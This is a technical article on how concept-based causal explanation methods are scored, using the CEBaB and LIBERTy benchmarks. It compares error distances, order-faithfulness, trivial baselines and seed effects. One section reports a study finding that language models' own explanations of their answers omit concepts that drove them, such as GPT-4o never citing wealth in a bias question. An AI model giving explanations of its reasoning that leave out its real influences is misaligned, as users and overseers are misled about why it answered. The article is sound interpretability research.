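| Mean effect (length 0.2) | 0.240 | 0.245 |

Under mean L2, reporting that noise has no effect scores better than reporting its exact average effect. This puts CONEXP at a slight disadvantage because it is built from averages. Noise could plausibly matter a lot in only a minority of texts, because a classifier may react to it only when nothing else in the review is decisive.

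Because PEHE uses squared errors, it also avoids the ranking changes that zero-mean noise in the references can cause under plain L2. But a few very wrong estimates can dominate the score. Both measures use the same per-pair errors, so a benchmark can report both with almost no extra computation.

### Distances for ordered and unordered classes

All three distances treat the star ratings as unrelated categories. In the lobster example, the classifier gave the rewritten review a probability of 0.35 for two stars. Suppose one estimate wrongly moves 0.10 of this to one star, and another moves it to five stars. Both have an L2 distance of 0.141, but the first gets the mean rating wrong by 0.1 stars and the second by 0.3.

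The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, takes the order into account. It is the smallest total distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. One adds the estimated effect to the original probabilities and compares the result with the classifier's output on the reference counterfactual. For star ratings, the distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities of at most one, two, three and four stars. The two estimates above have distances of 0.1 and 0.3 stars.

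This requires a sensible spacing between the classes. Star ratings have one, at least by convention, but diagnoses such as migraine, sinusitis and influenza do not. Total variation distance is a simple alternative for unordered classes. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the share of probability that the estimate puts in the wrong class. Both estimates above score 0.10.

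Total variation is easier to interpret than L2, whose value depends on how the error spreads over the classes. If one class's probability is 0.30 too high and another's is 0.30 too low, the L2 distance is 0.424. If the same error is split evenly, with two classes each 0.15 too high and two each 0.15 too low, it is 0.300. Merging classes can therefore raise L2 but never total variation. This is one reason L2 scores for two, three and five sentiment classes are not directly comparable.

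Toker and colleagues measured a model's reaction to a concept by adding up how much each class probability changed. This sum is twice the total variation distance. Halving their figures for age in the CV task shows that changing the age moves about 18% of GPT-4o's probability on average, compared with 46% under the rules of the task.

Neither alternative separates direction from size, so each could replace L2 but not the other two distances.

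### How much each concept change counts

Abraham and colleagues' formula is a plain average over pairs, but according to the caption of their main chart, the scores are averaged per aspect, which would give the four concepts equal weight. It is not entirely clear which average the chart shows.

The average can depend on whether each edit pair or each kind of change counts equally. Over all parts of CEBaB, 1,316 edit pairs change food between negative and unknown, compared with 208 for noise. A plain average over the full collection would give the food change a weight of 13.5% and the noise change 2.1%. If the twelve kinds of change counted equally, each would have a weight of 8.3%.

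With invented errors, the effect on a ranking looks like this:

| Method | Error on food (1,316 pairs) | Error on noise (208 pairs) | Average over pairs | Average over changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Method A has the lower average error if every pair counts equally, but method B does if every concept change counts equally. The average over pairs is the expected error on a pair drawn at random from the benchmark, so it would be the natural choice if the benchmark's frequencies matched those in actual use. But CEBaB's counts depend on which edits the crowdworkers received and how often their labels agreed, so they are a poor guide to how often a user will ask about food or noise.

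Gat and colleagues computed the average error separately for each of 24 changes (six for each of the four concepts, counting both directions) and then took the mean of those averages. LIBERTy later adopted the same weighting. A change with few pairs counts as much as one with many, even though its average error is noisier. If the pairs are independent and errors vary equally in both changes, the standard error for a change with 208 pairs is about 2.5 times that for one with 1,316. Publishing the error for each change would let readers apply their own weights.

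### LIBERTy's combined error distance

Toker and colleagues report a single score, the mean of L2 distance, cosine distance and norm difference. This makes it manageable to compare seven local explanation methods across five explained models and three datasets. It also prevents a method from looking good only because one measure misses its error. The reversed estimate of the lobster effect, which had a perfect norm difference, gets a combined score of 1.00, compared with 0.17 for the estimate of half the size.

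Very different estimates can also have the same combined error. An error of 0.34, the average for the best method on LIBERTy, could come from an estimate that points in exactly the right direction but is 0.51 too long, or from one that has the correct length of 0.5 but points 61 degrees away from the reference. The published results for each method, model and dataset give only the combined error, so readers cannot tell which case better describes them.

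Gat and colleagues published the three separate scores as well as their mean, and the separate scores show that the problem occurs in practice. The table gives these scores, averaged over five explained models, for two methods that tie on CEBaB: matching at random and matching with a sentence encoder trained on star ratings.

| Matching method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference | Mean of the three |
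|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Encoder trained on star ratings | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The trained encoder is clearly better on L2 distance and clearly worse on cosine distance. It probably picks reviews with about the same overall rating as the original, so the explained model's output hardly changes and the estimated effect is a short vector. A short vector limits the L2 error, as in the case where an estimate of zero beat one of the correct length. But its direction depends on small and largely irrelevant differences between the reviews.

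L2 distance and norm difference also shrink with the effects, but cosine distance does not, so it makes up more of the combined score when effects are small. If an estimate has the same length as the lobster effect but is at right angles to it, the combined score is 0.57, and cosine distance contributes 58% of it. If both vectors were a tenth as long, the score would fall only to 0.36, and cosine distance would contribute 93%.

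The models explained in LIBERTy differ widely in sensitivity. In the workplace-violence task, the summed change in Llama-3.1's class probabilities was between 0.21 and 0.23 for every concept, whereas for Qwen-2.5 it ranged from 0.60 to 1.31. The combined error for Llama-3.1 therefore depends more on direction, which is also the part that noise disturbs most easily when effects are small.

Averaging the three distances also changes how a method is scored for finding no effect. If an undefined cosine distance counts as 1, a zero estimate of the lobster effect scores 0.67, worse than the 0.57 for the estimate at right angles. L2 alone ranks the zero estimate as better. That order seems more sensible here, because the estimate at right angles implies that bad food raised the mean rating by 0.54 stars, when the rating actually fell by 1.45.

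### Errors in the average effect

The ICaCE-Error computes a distance for each text and then averages. Abraham and colleagues also define a CaCE-Error, which averages first. For one concept change,

CaCE-Error = Dist( mean reference effect, mean estimated effect ).

Errors on individual texts can cancel in the CaCE-Error. Suppose bad service has an effect of length 0.4 on one review and none on another, and a method swaps the two effects. With L2 as the distance, its ICaCE-Error is 0.4 and its CaCE-Error is zero. The method would describe the classifier's average behaviour exactly but would be useless for explaining either prediction.

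Abraham and colleagues define this score in an appendix but do not use it to evaluate any method. For global explanations, Toker and colleagues compare the order of the concepts instead of measuring a distance.

With L2 distance, the CaCE-Error for a concept change can never exceed the ICaCE-Error for the same pairs, but with norm difference it can. For example, a change might raise a class probability in one review and lower it by the same amount in another, while a method estimates a rise of that size in both. The method gets the magnitude right each time, so its ICaCE-Error is zero. Its CaCE-Error is above zero because the reference effects average to zero and the estimates do not.

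Squared L2 errors give an exact relation between the two levels:

PEHE² = (CaCE-Error)² + the variance of the individual errors around their mean.

The first term is the method's systematic error for that concept change, and the second is how much its errors vary from text to text. Noise in the reference counterfactuals mostly adds to the second term. If the noise averages zero, its contribution to the first term shrinks as the number of pairs grows, so CEBaB's imperfect edits should matter less when testing average effects than when testing individual ones. A habit that all editors share does not average out, so it remains in the first term.

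Abraham and colleagues also define a version of the score that compares the size of a concept's effect regardless of sign. As printed, the formula averages over texts before taking absolute values for the reference, but takes absolute values before averaging for the explanation method. If a concept raises the rating of some reviews and lowers that of others, the reference effects partly cancel but the estimates do not, so a method that gets every individual effect right would still have an error above zero. Taking the absolute values at the same stage on both sides would fix this.

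## Scoring the order of effects instead of their size

Many explanation methods, including the original forms of ConceptSHAP and TCAV, return importance scores that are not measured as changes in probability. Suppose a method scores education at 7 and volunteering at 1 for the top grade in the CV task. L2 distance and norm difference compare these scores with changes in probability, which cannot exceed 1, so the method gets a large error even if education does matter more. Cosine distance ignores the unit, but it evaluates one concept change at a time, so it cannot show whether the method ranks the changes correctly.

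Gat and colleagues proposed a weaker requirement, which they call order-faithfulness. Treating the model's output as a single number, a method S is order-faithful for two concept changes if

E[ S(change 1) ] > E[ S(change 2) ] exactly when CaCE(change 1) > CaCE(change 2).

The expectation is over datasets drawn from the process that generates the texts, and CaCE is the average causal effect over the same process. They give the example of a hiring model. Judging its fairness requires knowing whether gender counts for more than experience, and a correct ranking is enough to show that. They regard order-faithfulness as necessary for a faithful explanation. The comparison keeps the sign, so a change that lowers the output by 0.5 ranks below one that raises it by 0.1.

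### The theorem and its main premise

According to a theorem in the same paper, methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if three premises hold, and every non-causal method fails to be order-faithful in some setting.

1. The dataset is a random sample from the process over which the average effect is defined, and the causal graph is sufficient to identify that effect.
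2. The model's output on an approximate counterfactual equals its output on the true counterfactual plus an error that averages zero. A text that already has the required concept value serves as its own counterfactual, with no error.
3. The method reports the average difference between the outputs on the two versions of each text, one with the new concept value and one with the old.

The theorem is only as convincing as its second premise, that the errors average zero. This premise implies that the expected output on an approximate counterfactual equals the expected output under the intervention, E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ]. The method's expected score is then exactly the CaCE, which gives the correct size of the effects as well as their correct order.

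If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but a bias that affects only some estimates can change it. If two changes have effects of 0.20 and 0.15, and the method underestimates only the first, by 0.10, it will rank them in the wrong order however large the dataset is. This kind of error could easily occur when a language model edits a CV to change the applicant's age but not the education and experience that depend on it. The estimated total effect of age would then be wrong, but the estimate for a concept that influences no other concept might not be.

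For the second half, Gat and colleagues define a non-causal method as any function of the observed texts, the model's outputs on them and the concept's values. Their proof adds an unobserved confounder. In an invented example, a certificate raises a model's average score for applicants by 0.3, volunteering raises it by 0.1, and a non-causal method ranks the two correctly. In the data, the applicants with a certificate are exactly those who took a preparatory course, which nobody recorded.

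Now replace the model with one that adds 0.4 to the old score if the certificate is missing and subtracts 0.4 if the applicant did not take the course. The adjustments cancel for everyone in the data, so the method sees the same outputs and returns the same ranking. But giving a certificate to someone who never took the course removes the bonus and leaves the penalty. The certificate's effect is now 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is below that of volunteering. (The printed proof gives the adjustments the opposite signs, which would raise the effect to 0.7. Swapping them repairs the argument.)

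The construction shows that non-causal methods have no guarantee, but not that they usually fail. It also requires a model that receives the hidden variable directly instead of through the text, a simplification stated in the proof.

Matching on text similarity uses only texts, outputs and the value of the changed concept, so it fits the definition of a non-causal method. But Gat and colleagues also count a match as an approximate counterfactual. These two classifications can't both hold in the certificate example, where matching would fail because its errors would not average to zero. Whether the guarantee covers a matching method therefore depends on the data as well as the procedure.

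### Measuring order on individual texts

In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues turned the criterion into a score for individual texts. For a text and two concept changes, they subtract one change's reference effect from the other's, then do the same with the method's two estimates. The score is the share of classes in which the two differences have the same sign. An invented example from the CV task shows the calculation.

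| | Lowest grade | Middle grade | Top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference effect, master's degree | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Reference effect, volunteering | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Difference | −0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Method's score, master's degree | −6 | −1 | 7 |
| Method's score, volunteering | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | −4 | −2 | 6 |

The signs agree for the lowest and highest grades but not for the middle one, so the order-faithfulness is 2/3. Dividing all the method's scores by ten would not change that fraction, but it would cut the L2 distance for the master's degree from 8.9 to 0.6.

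Subtracting one effect from another also removes the output on the original text. That shared starting point makes random matching look better than it should on cosine distance, but it has no influence here.

For each pair of changes, the full score averages over the texts that have both, and then it averages over all pairs. LIBERTy's test texts have only three changes each, drawn at random, so each text allows three comparisons. This gives about 1,317 comparisons in the workplace-violence data. If every move from one value to another counts as a separate change, as the definition implies, about 1,340 pairs of changes could occur together in a text. Each pair then has about one text on average, and pairs that no text covers have to be left out of the score.

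### Ties and random guesses

If a method draws its estimates for both changes independently from the same distribution, either estimate is equally likely to be larger. Without ties, half of the signs agree on average, so a random method has an expected score of 0.5.

A tie occurs when a method gives two changes the same estimate. This can happen if a matching method picks the same texts for both, if a language model returns the original text unchanged both times, or if a method ignores the new value of the concept. The published definition counts entries that "agree in sign" and has no rule for zero. Read literally, it treats a tie in the estimates as a miss unless the reference effects are also tied. A random method that ties on 30% of entries would then score about 0.35.

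One published result suggests that ties count as misses. Explanations based on generated counterfactuals scored 0.10 for Llama-3.1 on the disease data. If ties earned half a point, the method would have had to reverse the order in at least 80% of entries, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that many entries were ties, but without the share of ties, readers can't tell how often the method was wrong and how often it found no difference.

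The published results do not include a random baseline. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) proposes a related check for another family of faithfulness measures, which should give worse scores to explanations built from random concepts. Several earlier measures failed this check.

### Results on LIBERTy

The table gives average scores for ranking concept changes on individual texts (local) and for ranking whole concepts over a dataset (global). The local scores are the published averages, and the global scores are means of the published averages for each dataset.

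| Method | How it estimates an effect | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | Finds similar texts with a model trained on the prediction task | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Concept-vector matching | Finds texts with similar predicted probabilities for all concepts | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Approx | Finds texts with the same predicted concept values | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Sentence-encoder matching | Finds texts with similar general-purpose representations | 0.65 | 0.73 |
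| Pretrained-model matching | Uses DeBERTa without task training | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Has Gemini rewrite the text | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LEACE | Erases linear traces of the concept from the model's representation | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV | Assigns Shapley values to concept directions | – | 0.41 |

LEACE's averages cover only the disease data and three fine-tuned models, because erasing a concept makes clear sense only when the concept can be absent. On the same data and models, generated counterfactuals have a local score of 0.47 and fine-tuned matching has 0.79. LEACE therefore scores about the same as generated counterfactuals on individual texts.

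The theorem concerns averages, so the score of 0.49 for generated counterfactuals does not by itself contradict it. Suppose one change has an effect 0.1 larger than another on every text, and each estimate is independently 0.3 too high or too low, with equal probability. The estimates are right on average, but the errors reverse the order in a quarter of the texts, so the local score is 0.75. With normally distributed errors, the score approaches 0.5 as the errors grow.

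Symmetric errors of this kind cannot lower the expected score below 0.5 unless ties count as misses. Generation averaged 0.36 on the disease data, so ties, systematic errors or both must have contributed. Much of the low overall average comes from Llama-3.1, for which generation averaged 0.27 across the three datasets. For the three fine-tuned models, generation averaged 0.56, above chance but well below matching.

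Better prompts help only a little. On the CV data, a prompt that specifies only the change scored 0.49 for the fine-tuned models. The best of the four prompts, which Toker and colleagues describe as fixing all other concepts, scored 0.58, while fine-tuned matching scored 0.79.

### Ranking whole concepts

The global score is closer to the theorem because it averages effects over texts before ranking. Toker and colleagues calculate a concept's reference importance by averaging the effect of each of its changes over texts, adding up the absolute values across the classes and taking the mean over the changes. The score is the share of concept pairs that the method puts in the same order as the reference importances do. Unlike the local score, it ranks concepts by the strength of their effects and ignores the direction.

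If the errors of generated counterfactuals averaged zero, this score would approach 1 as the number of texts grew. In the workplace-violence data, generation ordered about 16 of the 21 concept pairs correctly on average. In the disease data it ordered 10 of 21 correctly, which is no better than guessing. With 932 test pairs spread over seven symptoms, the averages are still somewhat noisy, but the disease result is better evidence against the theorem's premise than the local score of 0.49.

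Without ties, the global score is a rescaled Kendall's rank correlation τ, with τ = 2 × score − 1. A random ranking has an expected score of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for seven concepts and 0.14 for the eight concepts in the CV task. A score of 0.75 for one model on the CV data is therefore less than two standard deviations above chance, and small gaps between methods for a single model are weak evidence that one method is better.

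For selected cases, Toker and colleagues also list the three concepts that each of four methods ranks as most important. Every method misses at least one of the true top three in at least one case. For Qwen-2.5 on workplace violence, the true three are gender, department and age, but fine-tuned matching gives seniority instead of department. For GPT-4o on the CVs, fine-tuned matching gives age instead of race. For DeBERTa on the disease data, it finds all three concepts (light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness) but reverses the order of the last two.

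### What a correct order leaves out

Order-faithfulness gives every comparison the same weight. If two concept changes leave the probability of physical violence at 0.0010 and 0.0011, their order counts as much as that of two changes with effects of 0.60 and 0.05. This is a problem for Llama-3.1 on workplace violence, where all seven concepts have almost equal effects on the model and even fine-tuned matching had a local score of only 0.52. One remedy is to count only pairs whose reference effects differ by more than a threshold, or to weight each pair by the difference.

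A method can also order effects perfectly and still estimate them very badly. If the true effects on a class are −0.30 and −0.10, estimates of 0.20 and 0.40 are in the right order, but both indicate a rise in probability where there is a fall. Adding the same vector to all of a method's estimates never changes its local score. Someone who wants to know whether a concept matters, or by how much, therefore also needs an error distance, which LIBERTy reports alongside order-faithfulness.

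### Correlation as an alternative

Pearson correlation also ignores the unit of the importance scores, but it gives large differences more weight. Suppose three concepts have effects of 0.50, 0.02 and 0.01, and a method scores them 10, 1 and 2. The method orders two of the three pairs correctly, for an ordering score of 0.67, but the Pearson correlation is 0.99 because the two concepts it misorders have tiny effects. Pearson correlation can also penalize a method that orders every concept correctly, because it falls below 1 whenever the scores are not a linear function of the effects.

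Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, use Pearson correlation to test the explanations that language models write for their own answers. To measure a concept's effect, they edit the question to change the concept's value and compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the model's answers to the edited and original questions. They average this divergence over the concept's alternative values. The effect implied by the explanations is the share of them, across the original and edited questions, that present the concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two quantities across the concepts in a question.

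GPT-4o made the edits and judged which concepts the explanations cited. Because a question may contain only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues estimated the correlations with a Bayesian model that shares information between questions. They tested 30 questions from each of two datasets, with 50 responses per question. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
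|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual questions can still be informative. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations never cited wealth, which had an effect of 0.64, but always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. They also never cited the third concept, the activity the men had signed up for, which had an effect of 0.03. The plain correlation over these three concepts is −0.50, and the Bayesian model moves it towards the correlations for the other questions, giving −0.34.

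Near-equal effects are a problem here too. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three concepts in the bake-sale question had an effect of 0.03, so there was almost no variation in effects for the citations to correlate with. The score was still 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00.

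## Baselines that give an error score its meaning

Abraham and colleagues report an L2 distance of 0.74 for S-Learner, the lowest of the seven methods they tested on BERT with five star ratings. Random guessing scored 0.94 on the same task, far below the maximum of 2.83 that L2 distance can reach for differences of probability vectors. When they merged the ratings into two classes, random guessing scored 0.60, so an error of 0.74 there would be worse than guessing. The error depends on how large the reference effects are and how many classes they spread over, so a score means little without the score of a trivial estimate on the same test pairs.

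### Four trivial estimates

The random baseline draws two random probability vectors and returns their difference. Its expected cosine distance from the reference effect is exactly 1, whatever that effect is, because the two vectors are equally likely to be drawn in either order. Swapping them flips the estimate's sign, and the cosine distances of an estimate and its negative add up to 2.

The zero baseline reports that no concept change has any effect. For a reference effect r, its scores are

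L2 distance = ‖r − 0‖ = ‖r‖

norm difference = | ‖r‖ − 0 | = ‖r‖.

If an explanation always predicts zero effect, its Euclidean distance and norm difference, averaged over the test pairs, both equal the mean length of the reference effects. Its cosine distance is undefined. Abraham and colleagues did not report this baseline. It takes little computation, because the benchmark already has the reference effects and the baseline needs neither an explanation method nor another run of the explained model.

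On L2 distance, zero is at least as hard to beat as random guessing. The random estimate m averages zero, and the average distance to a set of points is never less than the distance to their mean, so

E‖r − m‖ ≥ ‖r − E[m]‖ = ‖r‖.

A method can beat the random baseline on L2 and still be less accurate than a prediction of no change. On norm difference, the random baseline can score better than the prediction of no change, because a random vector has nonzero length.

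A constant baseline gives every text the same estimate for a given concept change. If a method can't beat it, the method's use of the individual text is not improving the estimate. The natural constant is the mean reference effect, but calculating that requires counterfactuals. CONEXP approximates it by comparing averages over ordinary reviews. Diners who dislike the food may also tend to dislike the service, in which case CONEXP counts part of the effect of service as an effect of food.

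Approx, the matching baseline, tests whether a method does better than looking up a similar review. It matches reviews on concept values predicted by a classifier, and picks one at random when several fit. The BERT version of this classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.87 on the test set, so some matches will differ from the reference in a concept that should have stayed the same.

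### Results for BERT with five classes

The table gives the 2022 scores, averaged over five seeds. The last column averages the three distances in the way LIBERTy later did. Abraham and colleagues did not publish this average.

| Method | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
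| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

S-Learner scored best on L2, INLP on cosine distance and Approx on norm difference. Abraham and colleagues concluded that Approx best captured both the direction and the size of the effects. This is clearly right for size, but for direction they counted Approx as tied with INLP. On L2, which combines direction and size, Approx came third, only 0.01 ahead of CONEXP and TCAV.

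TCAV's scores help estimate the missing zero baseline. Its cosine distance is 1.00, and its L2 distance and norm difference are nearly equal, as they would be for very short vectors in uninformative directions. If every pair were like the average one, the identity linking the three distances would imply that TCAV's estimates have a length of about 0.04, compared with roughly 0.8 for the reference effects. This is an inference from averages, but the method's design makes it plausible. TCAV measures the slope of the output along the concept's direction and does not scale that slope up to the size of a real change in the review. Abraham and colleagues also passed the result through tanh, which limits each entry to between −1 and 1 but leaves small values almost unchanged.

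The cosine of 1.00 may have a separate cause. TCAV's direction only shows whether a review expresses an opinion of the food, so the method could easily give similar estimates for changing praise to criticism and criticism to praise, even though these changes have opposite reference effects.

If TCAV's estimates are as close to zero as they seem, a method that always reported zero would have scored about 0.80 on both L2 and norm difference. On L2, only S-Learner is clearly better than that. Approx, INLP and CONEXP are about level with it, and CausaLM and ConceptSHAP are worse. On norm difference, the random baseline scores 0.67, which is harder to beat than 0.80. Approx, S-Learner, ConceptSHAP and CONEXP beat it, while CausaLM, INLP and TCAV do not.

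For cosine distance, the hardest baseline to beat is a random review with the new concept value. Approx scores 0.61, no better than the 0.54 to 0.64 that Gat and colleagues measured for such reviews in separate runs, so most of its apparent accuracy on direction could come from the starting point it shares with the reference effect.

### Why averaging and matching make different errors

S-Learner and Approx use the same information: the predicted concept values and the requested change. Their scores differ because S-Learner averages over many reviews, while Approx uses a single review.

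A simplified model shows how this affects L2. Suppose the explained model's outputs on reviews with the same concept values scatter around their mean, with an expected squared distance of V. Approx's error is the difference between the outputs on the reference counterfactual and on the match. Both outputs scatter, so if they do so independently, the expected squared error is 2V. S-Learner, if its regression is accurate, replaces the outputs on the original and on the counterfactual with their means. Its error therefore contains the scatter of both texts, but the two texts come from the same diner and share much of their wording. If their deviations from the mean have correlation ρ, part of the error cancels:

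one matched review: 2V

S-Learner: 2V(1 − ρ)

k matched reviews, averaged: V(1 + 1/k).

Any positive correlation gives S-Learner a lower squared error than matching, which is consistent with their errors of 0.74 and 0.81. The last line shows that averaging the outputs on three matches, instead of using one, removes a third of matching's expected squared error, and that no number of matches can remove more than half.

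Averaging also shortens the estimate. An average vector is never longer than the average length of the vectors that went into it, and it is shorter whenever they point in different directions. If bad service moves one review from five stars to three and another from four to two, the average has smaller changes spread over four classes instead of two. S-Learner and CONEXP therefore tend to understate the size of individual effects, which increases their norm difference. Approx subtracts one real output from another, so its estimates tend to be about as long as real effects even when they point the wrong way. This probably explains much of why Approx does better on norm difference (0.44 against 0.54).

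INLP has the opposite profile to Approx on size. Its cosine distance is the lowest in the table, but its norm difference of 0.73 is not far below the estimated 0.80 for reporting zero, which suggests that its effects are usually much too small. Removing the food from the representation of a favourable review should lower the rating, and removing it from an unfavourable one should raise it, so INLP can get the direction right without using the new value. But when good food becomes bad, removal covers only part of the change. BERT's most probable rating fell by 0.82 stars on average when good food was left out, and by 1.90 when it was made bad.

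ConceptSHAP has the third-best norm difference, 0.56, but its L2 distance of 1.25 is far worse than random. Its estimates have roughly plausible sizes but point in the wrong direction slightly more often than the right one. Abraham and colleagues left open why ConceptSHAP and TCAV did so badly.

They offered two explanations for the ranking as a whole. The first is that the methods have access to different information. Approx and S-Learner receive the requested change and the predicted values of all concepts, CONEXP receives only the change, and TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM receive neither. INLP also receives neither, so it does not fit this explanation. Their second explanation, for INLP, is that it works directly with the explained model, as Approx does, whereas CausaLM trains a new one. CausaLM's estimate is the difference between the outputs of two separately trained classifiers, and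 these outputs could differ even on a text where the concept has no effect.

### The same methods with fewer classes

The L2 scores for BERT look very different when the star ratings are merged. The three-class version merges one star with two and four stars with five, and keeps three stars as a separate class. The two-class version drops the three-star reviews.

| Method | Two classes | Three classes | Five classes |
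|---|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| INLP | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| CONEXP | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Random | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.25 |

With two classes, TCAV has an L2 distance of 0.31, a norm difference of 0.30 and a cosine distance of 1.00, which again suggests that its estimated effects are close to zero. It still ties with S-Learner for second place on L2, and S-Learner's norm difference is also 0.30. Without a zero baseline in the table, a reader could take both for moderately successful methods. S-Learner captures some of the direction of the effects, with a cosine distance of 0.66, but on the other two measures it seems no better than reporting no effect.

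These figures make sense if BERT is nearly certain of its answer on most reviews. An edit then either barely changes the probabilities or moves nearly all the probability to the other class, which gives an effect of length about √2. An estimate of zero would be wrong when the edit flips the predicted class, and its L2 distance of 0.30 corresponds to about 21% of pairs. Approx would be wrong when BERT puts the match and the reference counterfactual in different classes, and its L2 distance of 0.19 corresponds to about 13% of pairs.

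All-or-nothing effects are also bad for constant estimates. Suppose a concept change flips the class in a share p of reviews, always in the same direction. The average L2 distances are

zero estimate: √2 p

exact mean effect: √2 × 2p(1 − p).

Reporting the mean effect gives a larger error than reporting zero whenever p is below one half. In the human ratings, turning service from negative to positive raised the share of favourable reviews by 0.25. If BERT's predictions flipped at that rate, reporting zero would score 0.35 and reporting the exact mean 0.53. Averaged over all twelve kinds of concept change, the same calculation gives 0.35 for zero and 0.42 for the exact means. CONEXP scores 0.51, and correlations between the concepts could account for some of the difference from 0.42. S-Learner avoids part of the problem because its estimate depends on the other concepts. If the food, ambiance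 and noise already determine the rating, its regression predicts little change when the service improves.

Approx loses its lead as the number of classes grows. A review with the right concept values will usually match the reference counterfactual in being favourable or unfavourable, but it could easily have four stars where the reference has five. That difference doesn't affect the score in the two-class task, but with five classes it adds as much to the L2 distance as confusing one star with five.

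### Matching and erasure on LIBERTy

In their 2026 tests on LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues averaged the outputs on three matched texts, which should reduce the noise of a single match. They also let Approx accept a text with one wrong concept value if no exact match exists. The table gives LIBERTy's combined error. Each dataset's figure covers all five explained models, except for LEACE.

| Method | Average | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
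|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Concept-vector matching | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Approx | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Sentence-encoder matching | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Pretrained-model matching | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| LEACE | – | – | 0.65 | – |

LEACE, the erasure method, has scores for only three models on the disease data. On that same subset, Approx averages 0.46 and fine-tuned matching 0.29, so the narrower test does not explain LEACE's high error. The error may be high partly because erasure can imitate removing a symptom but not adding one.

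The published results again include no random, zero or constant baseline. But Toker and colleagues report how much each concept change moves the class probabilities, as a sum of absolute changes, which allows a rough estimate of the zero baseline. With three classes, the length of an effect is between 0.61 and 0.71 times that sum. The sum averages about 0.51 over the concepts, models and datasets, so the reference effects have an average length of about 0.31 to 0.36. If an undefined cosine distance counts as 1, a method that always reports zero effect would have a combined error of about 0.54 to 0.57. This range is approximate because the calculation weights every concept equally, whereas the benchmark weights every concept change equally.

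All five matching methods beat that figure on average, though pretrained-model matching does so only narrowly. LEACE's 0.65 is worse than the 0.54 to 0.57 that the same calculation gives for its three models on the disease data. The averages also hide cases where a method does worse than reporting zero. For GPT-4o on the CVs, where the effects are small, reporting zero (assuming that no concept affects the model's judgement) would score around 0.50, which is better than Approx's 0.58 and concept-vector matching's 0.57.

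Approx has a lower combined error for BERT on LIBERTy (0.45) than on CEBaB (0.62), mostly because the effects in LIBERTy are smaller. Relative to the zero baseline, Approx does better on CEBaB. Always reporting zero would score about 0.87 there, and Approx removes nearly 30% of that error, compared with only about 20% on LIBERTy. Fine-tuned matching removes about 40% on LIBERTy.

The 2022 finding that simple matching beats most dedicated methods therefore only partly holds. Matching still beats concept erasure on the one dataset where Toker and colleagues could compare them, and on LIBERTy it also beats counterfactuals written by a language model, which had done better than matching on CEBaB. But LIBERTy does not include S-Learner, CONEXP or CausaLM. S-Learner was the closest rival to Approx in 2022 and did better than it on L2 distance with five classes. The best matching method is also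 no longer simple, because it requires training a separate encoder to predict the task's label. Without that training, the same kind of encoder has an error of 0.51, worse than Approx. Toker and colleagues think the training helps because the encoder learns to judge how similar texts are by what matters for the prediction.

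## What changes when the random seed changes

Fine-tuned matching, the best local method on LIBERTy, depends on a trained encoder, and three of the five models it explains needed training too. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the texts. A computer generates these choices from a number called the seed, so running the same code with a different seed can change the classifier, the explanation and the error score.

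One seed often controls several random steps, so it is hard to tell which step changed the score. The table lists five sources of randomness separately.

| Source | Effect on the reference effects | Effect on the estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the explained model | Changes them | Changes them | BERT gets a new output layer with random starting weights |
| Training the explanation method | None | Changes them | ConceptSHAP trains a small neural network |
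| Choosing a match | None | Changes them | Approx picks at random among the reviews that fit |
| Generating text | Changes them if the model writes the references | Changes them if the model writes the method's counterfactuals | ChatGPT samples its next word |
| Drawing the test set | Changes which ones count | Changes which ones count | LIBERTy draws three concept changes for each test text |

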